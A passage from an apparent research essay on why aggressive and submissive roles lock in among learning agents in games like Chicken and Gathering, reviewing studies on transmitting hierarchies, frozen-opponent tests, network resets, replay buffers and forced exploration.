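The most informative experiment tested whether a hierarchy can outlast the agents that formed it. Rachum and colleagues trained ten populations until their hierarchies settled. They then moved some of the experienced agents into new groups, filled the remaining places with untrained agents, and trained these newcomers, each of which had the label of the agent it replaced. They repeated this 30 times per population for each number of experienced agents from zero to four.

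The measure was fidelity, the share of newcomer pairs whose relation matched that of the agents they had replaced. Chance would give 50%. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, median fidelity was 80%.

The newcomers had new networks and no early wins. They faced two opponents that already played hawk or dove towards particular labels. A newcomer would learn to play hawk if both opponents yielded to it and dove if both attacked it. The newcomers then seem to have applied what they had learned to each other.

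A simple calculation supports this account. Two newcomers can learn their order from an experienced agent that ranks between them, because it attacks one and yields to the other. If two of six agents are experienced, there is a 50% chance that at least one ranks between a given pair of newcomers. If newcomers always order those pairs correctly and order the rest at random, fidelity averages 75%, with a median of five pairs out of six, or 83%. The experienced agents could have passed on this much of the order without either knowing all of it.

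Fidelity is measured only between pairs of newcomers, so it doesn't directly show that newcomers learned to yield to the experienced agents that dominated their labels, but the result is hard to explain otherwise. The result also shows that an agent's own history need not be what keeps it aggressive, since opponents that respond to its label as aggressive can teach a new agent with that label the same role.

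### When the early winner really is stronger

The two agents in Chicken are equals, so a first win is not evidence that the winner is the better fighter, though it is in many other contests. *Game theory in biology* describes two ways of modelling social dominance. In one, animals assess their relative fighting ability in each contest, and in the other, earlier wins and losses change their chances of winning against new opponents.

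Leimar and Bshary (2022) combine the two in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, which extends a model Leimar published in 2021. They simulate groups of eight animals with different fighting abilities. In each round of a contest between two animals, each is either aggressive or submissive. If both are aggressive, they fight, and the weaker one takes more damage.

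The simulated animals learn by an actor-critic method, which adjusts a policy using a learned estimate of reward. They also get a noisy impression of their strength relative to their opponent, and about half of the variation in that impression reflects real differences in strength. The learning rates and the degree to which an animal generalises from one opponent to the next evolve over many generations.

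In the vast majority of cases, the first contest between two animals settled which one dominated. Rank closely followed fighting ability, so this early timing alone doesn't show that luck was locked in. The average correlation between rank and ability was 0.85 to 0.89 in most versions of the model, and 0.75 to 0.80 in the versions where only the top rank brought any reward. A correlation of 0.87 means that ability accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in rank, with luck and everything else accounting for the rest.

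For these animals, a first win is good evidence of who would win the next fight, so it is reasonable for the winner to stay aggressive. This fits Perkes and Laskowski's self-assessment account. An agent in Gathering that aims better than its rival could be in the same position. It would win early and stay aggressive later, and giving the first success to its rival might change very little.

When fighters are equally strong, however, several outcomes can be stable. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* describes several that van Doorn and co-workers found in their models. In one, earlier winners become more aggressive and earlier losers less so. In another, which seems paradoxical, the loser of a fight ends up in the higher position. Because the fighters are equally matched, the result of the first fight serves only as a signal that lets them settle on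 different roles, and the opposite reading of that signal can work too.

A researcher could also copy Leimar and Bshary's test, which matched animals from established groups with new, inexperienced opponents of equal fighting ability. The animals kept what they had learned but had recovered from their injuries. High-ranked animals were more likely to win and low-ranked animals were more likely to lose, and the effect was clearly stronger for the low-ranked ones. If software agents are similar, the submission B learned in the early rounds may last longer than the aggression A learned.

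The top-ranked animals also took the most damage in these staged fights, because they fought hard against opponents that were their equals. Their aggression had carried over to a situation in which it harmed them more. A test like this can show whether a habit persists against new opponents, but finding out whether aggression is beneficial against them requires agents that don't already have the habit.

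Yielding also depends on fights carrying a penalty. When Leimar and Bshary removed every penalty for fighting from the model, the animals kept fighting and no hierarchy formed. Before assuming that A's opponents have learned to yield, a researcher should check that resisting A carries a penalty.

### Training new agents against frozen opponents

A researcher can test whether A's aggression depends on its opponents' yielding by freezing those opponents and training new agents against them in A's place. The researcher then trains the same kind of agent against untrained opponents, which have never met A. If aggression succeeds only against the frozen opponents, its success depends on what they have learned.

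The first half of the test trains new agents against saved copies of A's opponents. These copies no longer learn but still explore as much as they did in training. The new agents start from random weights, have the same settings as A, and explore widely. Because the opponents can't change, the new agents face an ordinary single-agent problem and should learn which behavior earns the most reward. If the opponents kept learning, a new agent's random play in its first rounds might teach them to stop yielding.

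Training new agents can reveal more than forcing A to be peaceful, which only compares A's policy with an alternative the researcher chose. A new agent can find other alternatives, such as not firing in Gathering until the apples begin to run out. It also starts without A's early wins, so if it becomes aggressive too, A's aggression can be explained without a fault in A's network.

In the second half, the naive opponents should be able to learn. An untrained opponent in Chicken plays hawk about half the time. If it is frozen, both actions earn 2 against it, so the new agent's choice would be uninformative. In Gathering, a frozen untrained opponent wanders and collects few apples. New agents might ignore it because it isn't worth removing, which would be little evidence of how they would treat a capable rival.

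| New agents against A's frozen opponents | New agents against naive opponents that also learn | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk in every run | Hawk in about half the runs | A's aggression rests on its opponents' yielding |
| Hawk in every run | Hawk in every run, and so are the opponents | The environment rewards aggression against anyone |
| Hawk in every run | Hawk in every run, but the opponents are doves | The new agents have a built-in advantage |
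| Dove in every run | Any result | Aggression isn't A's best reply, so A's own learning or exploration is at fault |

Ten runs of each half are usually enough to tell the first two rows apart in Chicken. If a new agent were equally likely to end up as hawk or dove against naive opponents, the chance of it becoming the hawk in all ten runs would be 1 in 1,024. The researcher should also record what each action earns against each group, to show how much hawk's advantage depends on the opponent yielding. Hawk earns 0.96 more per round than dove against a B that plays hawk 2% of the time, but the two earn the same against a B that plays hawk half the time.

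Gathering should produce the result in the second row, because its payoffs had the form of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If new agents fired at A's old opponents but not at naive opponents that had learned to collect apples, that would be evidence against treating Gathering as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The third row would show real differences in ability. If A has a larger network than B or learns faster, new agents with A's settings have the same advantage. The researcher can repeat both halves with new agents that have B's settings. If these agents also become hawks against A's frozen opponents, then an agent without A's advantages can also profit when those opponents yield.

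The new agents must also look like A to the opponents. In Chicken Coop, an agent chooses hawk or dove based on its opponent's label, so the opponents could resist a new agent with an unfamiliar label even if they never resist A. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the opponents don't yield. In games where agents see each other as images, the new agent needs A's colour or starting position if the opponents can use these to tell agents apart.

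The transmission experiment of Rachum and colleagues comes close to this design. Groups with two experienced agents correspond to the first half, and groups with none to the second, where fidelity should be about 50%. But every group with experienced agents also had at least two newcomers, so no newcomer trained against a full set of A's opponents. Rachum and colleagues mention training only for the newcomers, which implies that the experienced agents were frozen but doesn't confirm it. A direct test would replace one of the six agents and freeze the other five. If a middle-ranked agent's aggression is a best reply, its replacement should learn to play hawk towards the agents below it and dove towards those above.

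Frozen opponents can make aggression look better than it is, because a new agent may learn to exploit a weakness that a learning opponent would soon correct. In Gathering, for example, a frozen rival might stand still whenever another agent approaches from an unfamiliar direction. To check for this, the researcher can let the opponents learn again after the new agent's behavior has settled. If the new agent still plays hawk many rounds later and the opponents still yield, the roles sustain each other without A's history. If the opponents start to resist and the new agent stops playing hawk, the frozen test measured how well it exploited a fixed weakness, and A's aggression needs another explanation.

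## Resetting the network

If new agents learn to play dove against A's opponents, A's own learning or exploration keeps it aggressive, and the obvious remedy is to reset its network. Nikishin and colleagues proposed this in the paper that named primacy bias. At regular intervals, they gave the last few layers of an agent's network fresh random weights, kept its replay buffer, and let training continue.

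A limited literature search found no study that resets an aggressive or dominant agent. The measured effects below come from simulated robots, Atari games, cooperative teams and language models, so the claims about hawks are predictions.

### Choosing what to reset

How many layers to reset depends on how much the network has to learn about its input. When the input is an image, the early layers turn pixels into useful features, and the last layers turn those features into action values. With SPR, an Atari-playing descendant of the deep Q-network, Nikishin and colleagues got the best results by resetting only the last of five layers, and resetting the whole network noticeably hurt performance. With DrQ, which controls simulated robots from images, resetting the last three of seven layers worked slightly better than resetting one. Soft actor-critic received the robot's state as a short list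 of numbers and typically had only three layers, so Nikishin and colleagues reset the whole network.

By the same reasoning, a full reset would probably do little harm to a Chicken agent whose only input is its opponent's label. A Gathering agent should keep its early layers because it has to recognise apples and rivals in an image.

Soft actor-critic and DrQ both train an actor, which holds the policy, and a critic, which estimates action values. In DrQ, resetting the critic alone produced most of the benefit, though resetting everything was the most reliable. If an agent has learned to play hawk, resetting only its actor would probably achieve little, because the new actor would learn from a critic that still assigns hawk a high value.

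Nikishin and colleagues reset SPR every 20,000 steps and the other two agents every 200,000. They found that the first reset usually helped most and that one was enough on some tasks, but they recommend 3 to 10 resets per training run. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the benefit depends strongly on the interval between resets, so one failed schedule doesn't rule resets out.

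Resetting the optimizer made almost no difference. It keeps two running averages of past gradients, and with the usual settings one fades within about 10 updates and the other within about 1,000. It also didn't matter whether the reset layers got new random weights or their original ones. Unlucky initial weights were therefore not the problem in these tasks, although they may be for an agent whose initial weights happened to favour playing hawk.

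Keeping the buffer mattered more than any other choice. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied DrQ's buffer at every reset, the agent had to relearn almost from scratch.

### What resets achieved

The main results are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the scores. The Atari scores put random play at 0 and a human player at 1.

| Agent | Tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
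| SPR | 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| Soft actor-critic | 10 control tasks | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | 19 control tasks | 569 | 762 |

Two standard methods for preventing overfitting did much worse than resets. Soft actor-critic scored 501 on its own, but only 412 with a penalty on large weights and 219 with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

But each row of the table compares the best settings found without resets to the best settings found with them, and those settings can differ. When soft actor-critic's other settings stay at their defaults, the effect of resets depends heavily on the replay ratio:

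| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled the score. At one update per step, the score was lower with resets, though the difference could be noise. Resets mainly let an agent reuse its data heavily without the usual harm. An aggressive agent trained with few updates per step probably has less of this harm to undo.

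Even at 32 updates per step, resets brought no major benefit on cheetah-run, where the ordinary agent already succeeded. The score dropped after each reset and recovered within a few thousand steps. On hopper-hop and humanoid-run, the agent recovered and then did better than before.

*Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) lists the need for a high replay ratio as one limitation of resets. It also describes resets as ineffective for deep Q-networks and for tasks that require a lot of exploration, such as MiniGrid's small grid worlds. The agents in Gathering and in the apple commons were deep Q-networks, so resets may not help them. The evidence is mixed, though, because SPR belongs to the same family and did benefit from resets.

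### Repairing learning, not exploration

The pole-swinging agent described earlier, which used DrQ, learned nothing from the successes in its buffer. With resets, the same kind of agent learned a nearly optimal policy. Nikishin and colleagues conclude that the resets solved a problem of optimization rather than exploration.

For a hawk, this means a reset can help when the buffer already holds good evidence for dove. But it gives no reason to expect a reset to make the agent look for peaceful alternatives it has never tried. If epsilon was 0.1 before the reset, it is still 0.1 afterwards, so a truce that takes five particular moves remains almost as hard to find.

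A successful reset doesn't show what was wrong with the network. In another DrQ run, on a task where a simulated walker has to stand, the action values rose far too high and stayed there for hundreds of thousands of steps, and resets fixed this too. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that recent work has moved away from early overfitting as an explanation and towards measurable faults, such as dead neurons and growing weights. A full reset removes all of these. If it cures A's aggression, the network was probably at fault, but A's early wins may not have caused the fault.

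### Avoiding the drop after a reset

A freshly reset agent acts badly until it has relearned its task. A robot learning to walk only loses some reward in the meantime, because its mistakes don't change the physics of its environment. In a game, the opponents keep learning, and a few thousand rounds against a previously aggressive agent that now plays badly may change how they play.

*AltNet* avoids the drop by training two networks that take turns acting. While one acts, the passive one learns from its experience through a shared buffer. At each switch, the passive network starts acting, and the other is reset with fresh weights and becomes passive. With one update per step, the networks switch every 100,000 steps. A reset network therefore trains for a full interval before it acts.

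The method from *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* also keeps several networks and resets one at a time, but a newly reset network can still influence the agent's actions. *AltNet* compares these methods on four robot tasks by their average score over the whole of training:

| Method, using soft actor-critic | 1 update per step | 4 updates per step |
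|---|---|---|
| No resets | 430 | 409 |
| Ordinary resets | 467 | 565 |
| Ensemble with resets | 510 | 585 |
| Alternating networks | 543 | 617 |

The small advantage of ordinary resets at one update per step comes entirely from quadruped-run. On the other three tasks, agents with ordinary resets averaged 434, compared with 448 without resets, which fits the earlier finding that resets don't help much at this ratio.

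Further tests on quadruped-run looked at why alternation works. Cutting the buffer from a million steps to 400,000 noticeably lowered performance. So did stopping the resets after 400,000 steps, even though the agent seemed to have nearly finished learning by then. Using four networks instead of two didn't improve performance further, which suggests that the variety of policies wasn't the main benefit.

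Alternation also worked with PPO. On a simulated ant trained for 10 million steps, ordinary resets made performance collapse because the new network had no stored experience to learn from. With alternating networks, the agent scored nearly twice as much as plain PPO. It also kept its score, because the passive network had been learning from the active one's fresh experience.

When A is a hawk, another advantage of alternation is that B never meets a randomly behaving A. If the new network takes over as a dove while B is still playing as before, the change must have come from A's side. This should happen when A's old network was at fault and the shared experience favours dove. If B yields, however, the new network learns passively from a steady run of successful hawk rounds and should take over as another hawk. Alternation is therefore a clean way to repair a faulty network, but it should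 leave roles that depend on yielding intact.

### Resetting only part of the system

Some methods reset only the neurons that contribute little. Dohare and colleagues reset neurons with low utility, and Sokar and colleagues reset dormant ones. *PRIME* (2026) extends this approach to cooperative teams of agents that share one network and train with a multi-agent version of PPO. It gives a mathematical bound that supports resetting only the dormant neurons rather than disturbing every weight.

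Such a reset could be informative for a hawk because it changes little at first. If the new neurons start with no influence on the output, A plays exactly as before, without a burst of random play, so B has nothing new to react to. If A then becomes less aggressive while a copy that wasn't reset stays aggressive, A had probably lost some of its ability to learn.

Distillation trains a fresh network to imitate the old one. This is useful when the old behaviour is worth keeping, but it is less suitable here because it would copy the aggression into the new network.

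Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action, and train mostly on its predictions. Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, found that resetting such an agent made it worse on a hopping task, even at 32 agent updates per step. The problem was instead training the world model too often. Performance fell significantly when they updated it five or ten times as often as the default of once every 250 steps.

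They therefore reset the last two hidden layers of the world model every 20,000 steps but did not reset the agent. This significantly improved performance on three of four tasks when the model trained ten times as often as usual. The gain was much smaller for a second algorithm, DreamerV2, when each version used its best settings. Across 20 control tasks, it scored 783 with resets and 762 without, a difference well within the margin of error.

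In a game, a world model also has to predict the opponents. The model of the hawk A may have learned from the early rounds that B always yields, and may keep predicting this after B has begun to resist. A would then practise against an outdated version of B, and resetting A's policy wouldn't help. Comparing the model's predictions of B's next move with B's actual move would reveal the problem.

### Reference resets in language models

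In language-model training, a "reset" can leave the model's own weights unchanged. Many training methods penalise a model for moving away from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report by NVIDIA, describes how this penalty can come to dominate training and make the updates smaller and smaller. The remedy is to replace the reference with a recent copy of the model and restart the optimizer.

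NVIDIA's researchers performed several reference resets while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and puzzles. Performance began to decline near the end of the first stage, then improved again after a reset under the same training setup. The final model scored 14.7% higher on mathematics than the starting model, but this gain reflects the whole training recipe, including other changes made during training.

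*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares reference resets with weakening the penalty at each stage. In theory, both lead to the same optimal policy if every stage runs to completion. In practice, reference resets worked best, followed by weakening the penalty and then keeping it fixed.

A reference reset could make aggression harder to reverse. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

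reference probability × exp(reward / β).

Suppose A's reference plays hawk half the time, B always plays dove, and β is 1. Hawk earns 1 more than dove, so A settles at playing hawk 73% of the time. If this policy becomes the new reference, A moves to 88%, and after another reset, to 95%. Now let B switch to always playing hawk, so that dove earns 1 more. With the original reference, A would drop to 27% hawk. If the 95% policy has become the reference, A drops only to 88%, because the penalty now keeps it close to a policy that it learned when hawk was succeeding.

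### Keeping or clearing the hawk's buffer

In the robot tasks, keeping the buffer was clearly right because the same physics still applied. A hawk's buffer also records how its opponents used to behave, and they may have changed.

If B has only recently begun to resist, the earlier rounds in which it played dove can still make up most of the buffer, and a reset network trained on the whole buffer may learn to play hawk again. The researcher should then discard the rounds from before B changed and keep the rest.

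If nobody knows when B changed, clearing the whole buffer keeps the agent from training on victories from before the change. The agent then has to collect new experience, but this takes far less time in Chicken than in a task like learning to walk. The loss would be larger in Gathering, where an agent has to learn to find apples and aim a beam.

The predicted result depends on why A was aggressive:

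| Why A plays hawk | Reset A and keep its buffer | Reset A and clear its buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Its network is faulty, and dove would earn more | Dove, quickly, if the buffer supports dove | Dove, more slowly |
| It stopped trying dove, and dove would earn more | Uncertain, since the buffer says little about dove | Dove, if the new network explores enough |
| Its opponents yield | Hawk | Hawk, after a short interruption |

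The second row is the hardest to interpret, because an agent whose policy network has been reset also explores more at first. A useful comparison is a copy of A that keeps its weights but has to play dove as often as the reset agent does.

### Resetting one agent or all of them

Suppose A is the hawk, B is the dove, and only A is reset, with an empty buffer. The softmax equations of Kianercy and Galstyan predict that B will not have an even chance of taking over, even though A plays randomly after the reset.

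With both temperatures at 0.25, A plays hawk 98% of the time before the reset and B 2%. Right after the reset, A's share is 50% and B's is still 2%. A remains the more aggressive of the two, so it stays on the side of the dividing line that leads back to hawk. With a learning rate of 0.01 for both agents, the equations give the following recovery:

| Rounds after the reset | A's hawk share | B's hawk share |
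|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 20 | 66% | 4% |
| 40 | 77% | 5% |
| 60 | 84% | 5% |
| 95 | 90% | 5% |

B becomes slightly bolder, but A learns that playing hawk is rewarding before B can take advantage. Different learning rates change the speed but not the outcome. The equations leave out luck, which could still reverse the roles if single rounds change the agents' values a lot.

Over the first 20 rounds, A would play hawk only about 60% of the time, so measuring then would misleadingly suggest that the reset had worked. The researcher should wait until both agents' hawk shares have stopped changing.

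Resetting only B should fail for the same reason. B would start out playing hawk half the time against an opponent that plays hawk 98% of the time, and would soon learn to yield again.

Resetting both agents and emptying their buffers removes any lead and restarts the contest for roles, so B should become the hawk in about half of the runs. This test of lock-in takes little compute because a researcher can repeat it many times from one saved point. If A became the hawk again in 20 out of 20 runs, which has about a one in a million probability of happening by luck, A would almost certainly have a built-in advantage. Resetting the agents to their original weights instead of new ones would show whether those weights gave A the advantage.

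Keeping both buffers would spoil this test. A's buffer shows hawk earning 4 and dove earning 3, while B's shows dove earning 1 and hawk earning 0. Both networks would relearn their old roles from these records, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that luck had played no part in assigning the roles.

In larger groups, the agents that haven't been reset can lead the reset agents back to their old ranks. The newcomers in the earlier experiment by Rachum and colleagues were in effect reset PPO agents, and they largely recreated the order of the agents they replaced. They trained at ten times the learning rate used to form the original hierarchies, so reset agents training at the original rate might take longer. If all six agents were reset, the group would probably form a new order, since the old one is only one of 720 possible rankings.

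Researchers have reset whole groups of agents, but only in cooperative tasks. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Reset Replay*, trained teams to fight battles in the game StarCraft II against opponents controlled by fixed, hand-written rules. At each reset, every agent's network moved part of the way back to its starting point:

new weights = 0.8 × current weights + 0.2 × initial weights.

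The resets also covered the team's shared critic but left the agents' replay buffer intact. This let the teams train at 50 updates per training episode instead of one, and they won far more often after the same number of steps. Without the resets, performance at that replay ratio fell sharply in both scenarios tested. Resetting all the agents at once therefore doesn't have to destroy their coordination.

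Resetting could not restart a contest for roles in these teams, because all the agents on a team shared the same goal and their opponents never learned. The same method would probably leave the roles of a hawk and a dove in place. Each agent would keep most of its weights and all of its old experience, and if the initial weights had favoured A, every reset would restore some of that advantage.

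## Forcing the agents to explore again

A reset gives A a new network but leaves its epsilon or temperature unchanged. Forced exploration keeps what A has learned but makes it act differently for a while. If A stopped trying dove too soon, a modest number of dove rounds may be enough. If instead B's yielding sustains A's aggression, far more exploration is needed because it has to change what B does.

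The published experiments on forced exploration used coordination games, a team video game and language models, so the claims below about hawks are calculations or predictions.

### Raising the exploration rate

The simplest method is to raise epsilon for a set number of rounds and then lower it again. This suits an agent that has stopped trying dove. It doesn't break up roles, even if both agents explore more, because at any epsilon below 1 each agent still plays its usual action more than half the time.

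Raising the temperature can break up roles, because softmax choice depends on the size of the gap between action values. When A plays hawk less reliably, dove's advantage for B shrinks. B then plays hawk more often, which shrinks hawk's advantage for A. A policy-gradient agent can also use a temperature, dividing its scores by it before the softmax. With two actions, dividing by 2 raises a probability of 0.1% to about 3%, and dividing by 3 raises it to about 9%.

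An entropy bonus adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the quantity the agent maximises. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how OpenAI used PPO with an entropy bonus to train OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the video game Dota 2. In early training, a coefficient of 0.01 worked best. Lower values made exploration harder, and higher values did much worse because they made the agents' actions too random.

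A bonus of that size would do little to change how an established hawk plays. Kianercy and Galstyan show that a softmax learner at temperature T in effect maximises its expected reward plus T times its entropy, so the entropy coefficient acts as a temperature. When B yields, hawk earns A 1 point more than dove, and A would need a coefficient of about 0.22 to keep playing dove in even 1% of rounds. PPO programs often rescale their rewards or advantages, so these numbers don't transfer exactly.

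The entropy bonus is also slow to revive a rare action, because the update multiplies its effect by the action's probability, just as it does with reward. The bonus is therefore better at preventing a collapse in exploration than at reversing one. Suppose B always plays hawk, so that dove earns A 1 point more than hawk, and A plays dove once in 1,000 rounds. An entropy coefficient of 0.01 would strengthen the push back towards dove by only about 7% compared with reward alone.

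### Imposing whole peaceful encounters

Random noise that changes at every step rarely produces a complete truce. Suppose A, in Gathering, prefers to fire whenever a rival is in range. The researcher could raise epsilon, or could pick 5% of encounters at random and block A's beam until the rival leaves:

| Method | Chance of holding fire for 5 steps | For 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon 0.1 | 5 in a million | Practically zero |
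| Epsilon 0.5 | 1.6% | 7 in 100 million |
| Epsilon 1 | 51% | 7% |
| Peace imposed in 5% of encounters | 5% | 5% |

When encounters are long, imposing peace in one encounter out of 20 produces almost as many truces as acting completely at random, and A can behave normally in the rest.

A deep Q-learner can learn from the imposed encounters directly because it is off-policy. A policy-gradient agent has to correct for actions it didn't choose. It weights each one by the probability that its policy would take that action, divided by the probability with which the action occurred. If A would play dove in 0.1% of rounds and the researcher imposes it in 5%, A gets 50 times as many dove rounds, but each counts for a fiftieth as much. The average update is unchanged but less noisy.

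Using a temperature avoids this problem if the update treats the flattened policy as A's own policy. In the same two-action example, dividing the scores by 2 makes the average update about 15 times larger.

### Conditions in which a neglected action pays

OpenAI also encouraged exploration by varying the game. Dota 2 contains a powerful neutral creature called Roshan, which stays in one place. Early in training, the agents were far too weak to kill it, and by the time they were strong enough, they would have learned never to approach it. OpenAI therefore set Roshan's health at random between zero and its full value, so that in some games even weak agents could kill it.

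This remedies the hot stove effect by sometimes making the avoided action easy. In a contest between a hawk and a dove, B most resembles an agent avoiding Roshan, because it lost its early clashes and stopped resisting. In Gathering, the researcher could let B withstand a random number of extra hits in each episode, so that resisting sometimes works.

The researcher could make peace rewarding for A by varying how fast apples grow back. The 12 agents in the apple commons gave up tagging while apples were plentiful, so episodes with plentiful apples should give A practice at collecting them beside a rival. But if A can see how many apples there are, it may learn to be peaceful when they are plentiful and to fire when they are scarce. Its behaviour in the original environment would then not change.

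OpenAI also tested randomization against an aggressive habit in OpenAI Five. At one stage, the agents preferred to stay together as a group of five in one lane (a path between the two bases) and fight any opponent they met. This brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the group gave up the resources in the other lanes. OpenAI responded by assigning each hero to a random set of lanes and penalizing it for leaving them. OpenAI later compared training with and without these assignments and found little difference. The agents may have been able to drop the habit without help, or other randomization in the game may have been enough.

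A researcher can also randomize the payoffs. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) studies Stag Hunt, a game in which two players each choose between hunting a stag together and catching a hare alone. In one version, two stag hunters earn 4 each, two hare hunters earn 1 each, and a hare hunter whose partner chose stag earns 3. Tang and colleagues prove that if a lone stag hunter loses 10, two ordinary policy-gradient agents with random starting policies end up hunting stag at most 16% of the time. If the loss is 100, the limit is 2%.

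Tang and colleagues train pairs of agents in many versions of the game with random payoffs, test the resulting policies in the original game, and continue training the best pair there. In Stag Hunt, with all payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the chance of finding the stag outcome is at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ after N versions, or over 99% after ten. When the agents use PPO, Tang and colleagues first retrain only the value estimates under the original payoffs, so that outdated estimates don't disrupt the policy.

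The stag outcome survives the return to the original payoffs because neither player gains by switching to hare alone. Mutual dove in Chicken isn't stable in this way, because a player facing a dove earns 4 by playing hawk and only 3 by playing dove. Two agents that learned to play dove under altered payoffs would start drifting back towards one hawk and one dove as soon as the original payoffs returned. Randomized payoffs can therefore help agents find a stable outcome they have overlooked, but they can't keep agents at an unstable one after the original payoffs return.

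### Rescuing language models from entropy collapse

Language-model researchers have tested ways to restore exploration after it collapses, as well as ways to preserve it. *Long-MDR* describes a rescue procedure for an agent that answers questions by searching the web and inspecting images. The procedure compares moving averages of the policy entropy and the answer score. If several checks in a row show that entropy has dropped sharply while the score has stayed flat, it restores the network and optimizer from a checkpoint saved before the drop. Training then resumes with an entropy coefficient of 0.005 and a learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁶.

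In the reported run, training resumed from step 20. Entropy recovered, and the agent reached a higher validation score than in the original run, with 42.3% on a difficult visual browsing test at step 25. This is encouraging, but it is one run that introduced the rollback, the bonus and the lower learning rate together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. Going back to an earlier checkpoint makes sense because a bonus only slowly raises the probability of a rare action, and the earlier policy still gives the alternatives a reasonable probability.

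The monitoring rule would wrongly flag a hawk as collapsed. When A settles into its role, its entropy falls, and its reward stays flat at 4 because A can't earn more. A researcher would need a different trigger, such as evidence that imposed peace brings more reward than aggression. Rolling back A alone would also leave it facing a B that still yields. To replay the contest for roles, the researcher has to restore both agents to checkpoints from before the roles formed.

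Other methods try to prevent entropy from collapsing. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found that even the numerical precision of the calculations affects entropy. They propose controlling entropy during training by adjusting either the advantages or the clipping limits. Models trained this way performed better and could still learn well in new environments afterwards. For a hawk, the ability to keep learning is the more relevant benefit, because it needs to adapt when its opponents change.

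*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a finding that updating only on the tokens where a model is most uncertain improves performance more efficiently, especially in larger models. The equivalent for A would be to skip updates on rounds when it was already almost certain to play hawk.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that reduced entropy collapse and improved accuracy by giving a model a bonus for final answers it had rarely produced. A similar bonus could work well in Gathering. Agents would receive it for each completed peaceful encounter, and it would shrink as such encounters became common. This would reward the whole truce rather than random moves that happen to interrupt the firing.

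More exploration isn't always better for language models either. A later version of the search agent in *What Broke & Why* had the opposite problem from the first, with entropy so high that its output became incoherent. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) argues for exploring at the start of a response, because forcing variety later tends to make the response worse.

### Heating and cooling can change the outcome for good

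Temporary exploration can have permanent effects when several agents learn together. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) use the same averaged model of softmax learning as Kianercy and Galstyan but let the temperatures change over time. They compare two schedules. One starts with high exploration and reduces it steadily to zero. The other is cyclical, with exploration that starts low, peaks around the middle of the run and then falls to zero.

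Their version of Stag Hunt has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Hare** | 2, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Hunting stag earns more than hunting hare only if the partner hunts stag more than 60% of the time. Exploration pushes both players towards hunting stag 50% of the time, where hare earns 1.75 on average and stag earns 1.5. In the cyclical run, the players began by hunting stag, switched to hare as exploration rose, and stayed with hare after exploration fell back to zero, so each ended up earning 1.5 instead of 3.

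The switch is sudden. Solving the equations for two players with equal temperatures shows that they still hunt stag 82% of the time just below a temperature of 0.363, but only about 2% of the time just above it, where the first outcome no longer exists. Lowering the temperature again doesn't restore stag hunting, because hunting hare is also stable. Two pairs with the same final temperature can therefore behave differently because one was once hotter, an effect called hysteresis.

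Leonardos and Piliouras explain the jump with a theorem about where the learners can come to rest. It covers two-action coordination games, in which each player does best to match the other. These games also have a mixed equilibrium, where each player takes the first action with a certain probability. If both probabilities are above one half, as in Stag Hunt, where both are 0.6, the learners can rest only with both probabilities above their equilibrium values or both at most one half. Because of the gap between these regions, the learners can't move gradually from one to the other. If even one player explores enough, both move to the lower region, and when exploration ends, they settle on the second action.

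Exploration therefore favours the risk-dominant outcome, the one that is safer against an unpredictable partner. This is the worse outcome in Stag Hunt, but in another of the games studied it is better for both players, and exploration leads them to it.

A second theorem shows that the gain or loss from exploration has no upper limit. In one example game, two players earn 100 each if both choose the first action and 2 each if both choose the second. A player who chooses the first action alone earns 0, while the partner earns 99. The first action is better only if the partner chooses it more than two-thirds of the time, so a burst of exploration can move a pair from 100 each to 2 each. Replacing the 0 with 1.5 lowers the threshold to one-third, and the same exploration can then move a pair from 2 each to 100 each. Raising the top payoff further increases the ratio between these two outcomes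 without limit.

Larger games gave mixed results too. In a game with ten actions per player, Leonardos and Piliouras started the learners from 100 different positions. After a cycle of strong exploration, all ended at the best outcome. When one player explored less, all ended at the same slightly worse outcome, including those that had started close to the best one. In both cases exploration removed the influence of the starting point, as a remedy for lock-in should, but it didn't always lead to a better outcome.

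The third type of game, Battle of the Sexes, is the closest to Chicken because the players prefer different outcomes. If both choose the first action, player 1 earns 1.5 and player 2 earns 1. If both choose the second, player 1 earns 1 and player 2 earns 2. If their choices don't match, both earn nothing. The resting points now form one connected set, and the result depended on how strongly and when each player explored. When player 1 kept the same cyclical exploration schedule, changing player 2's schedule changed the outcome.

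Against a partner who acts at random, player 1 gets a higher expected payoff from the first action and player 2 from the second. The player that stops exploring first therefore tends to settle on the action it prefers, and the other then does best to match it.

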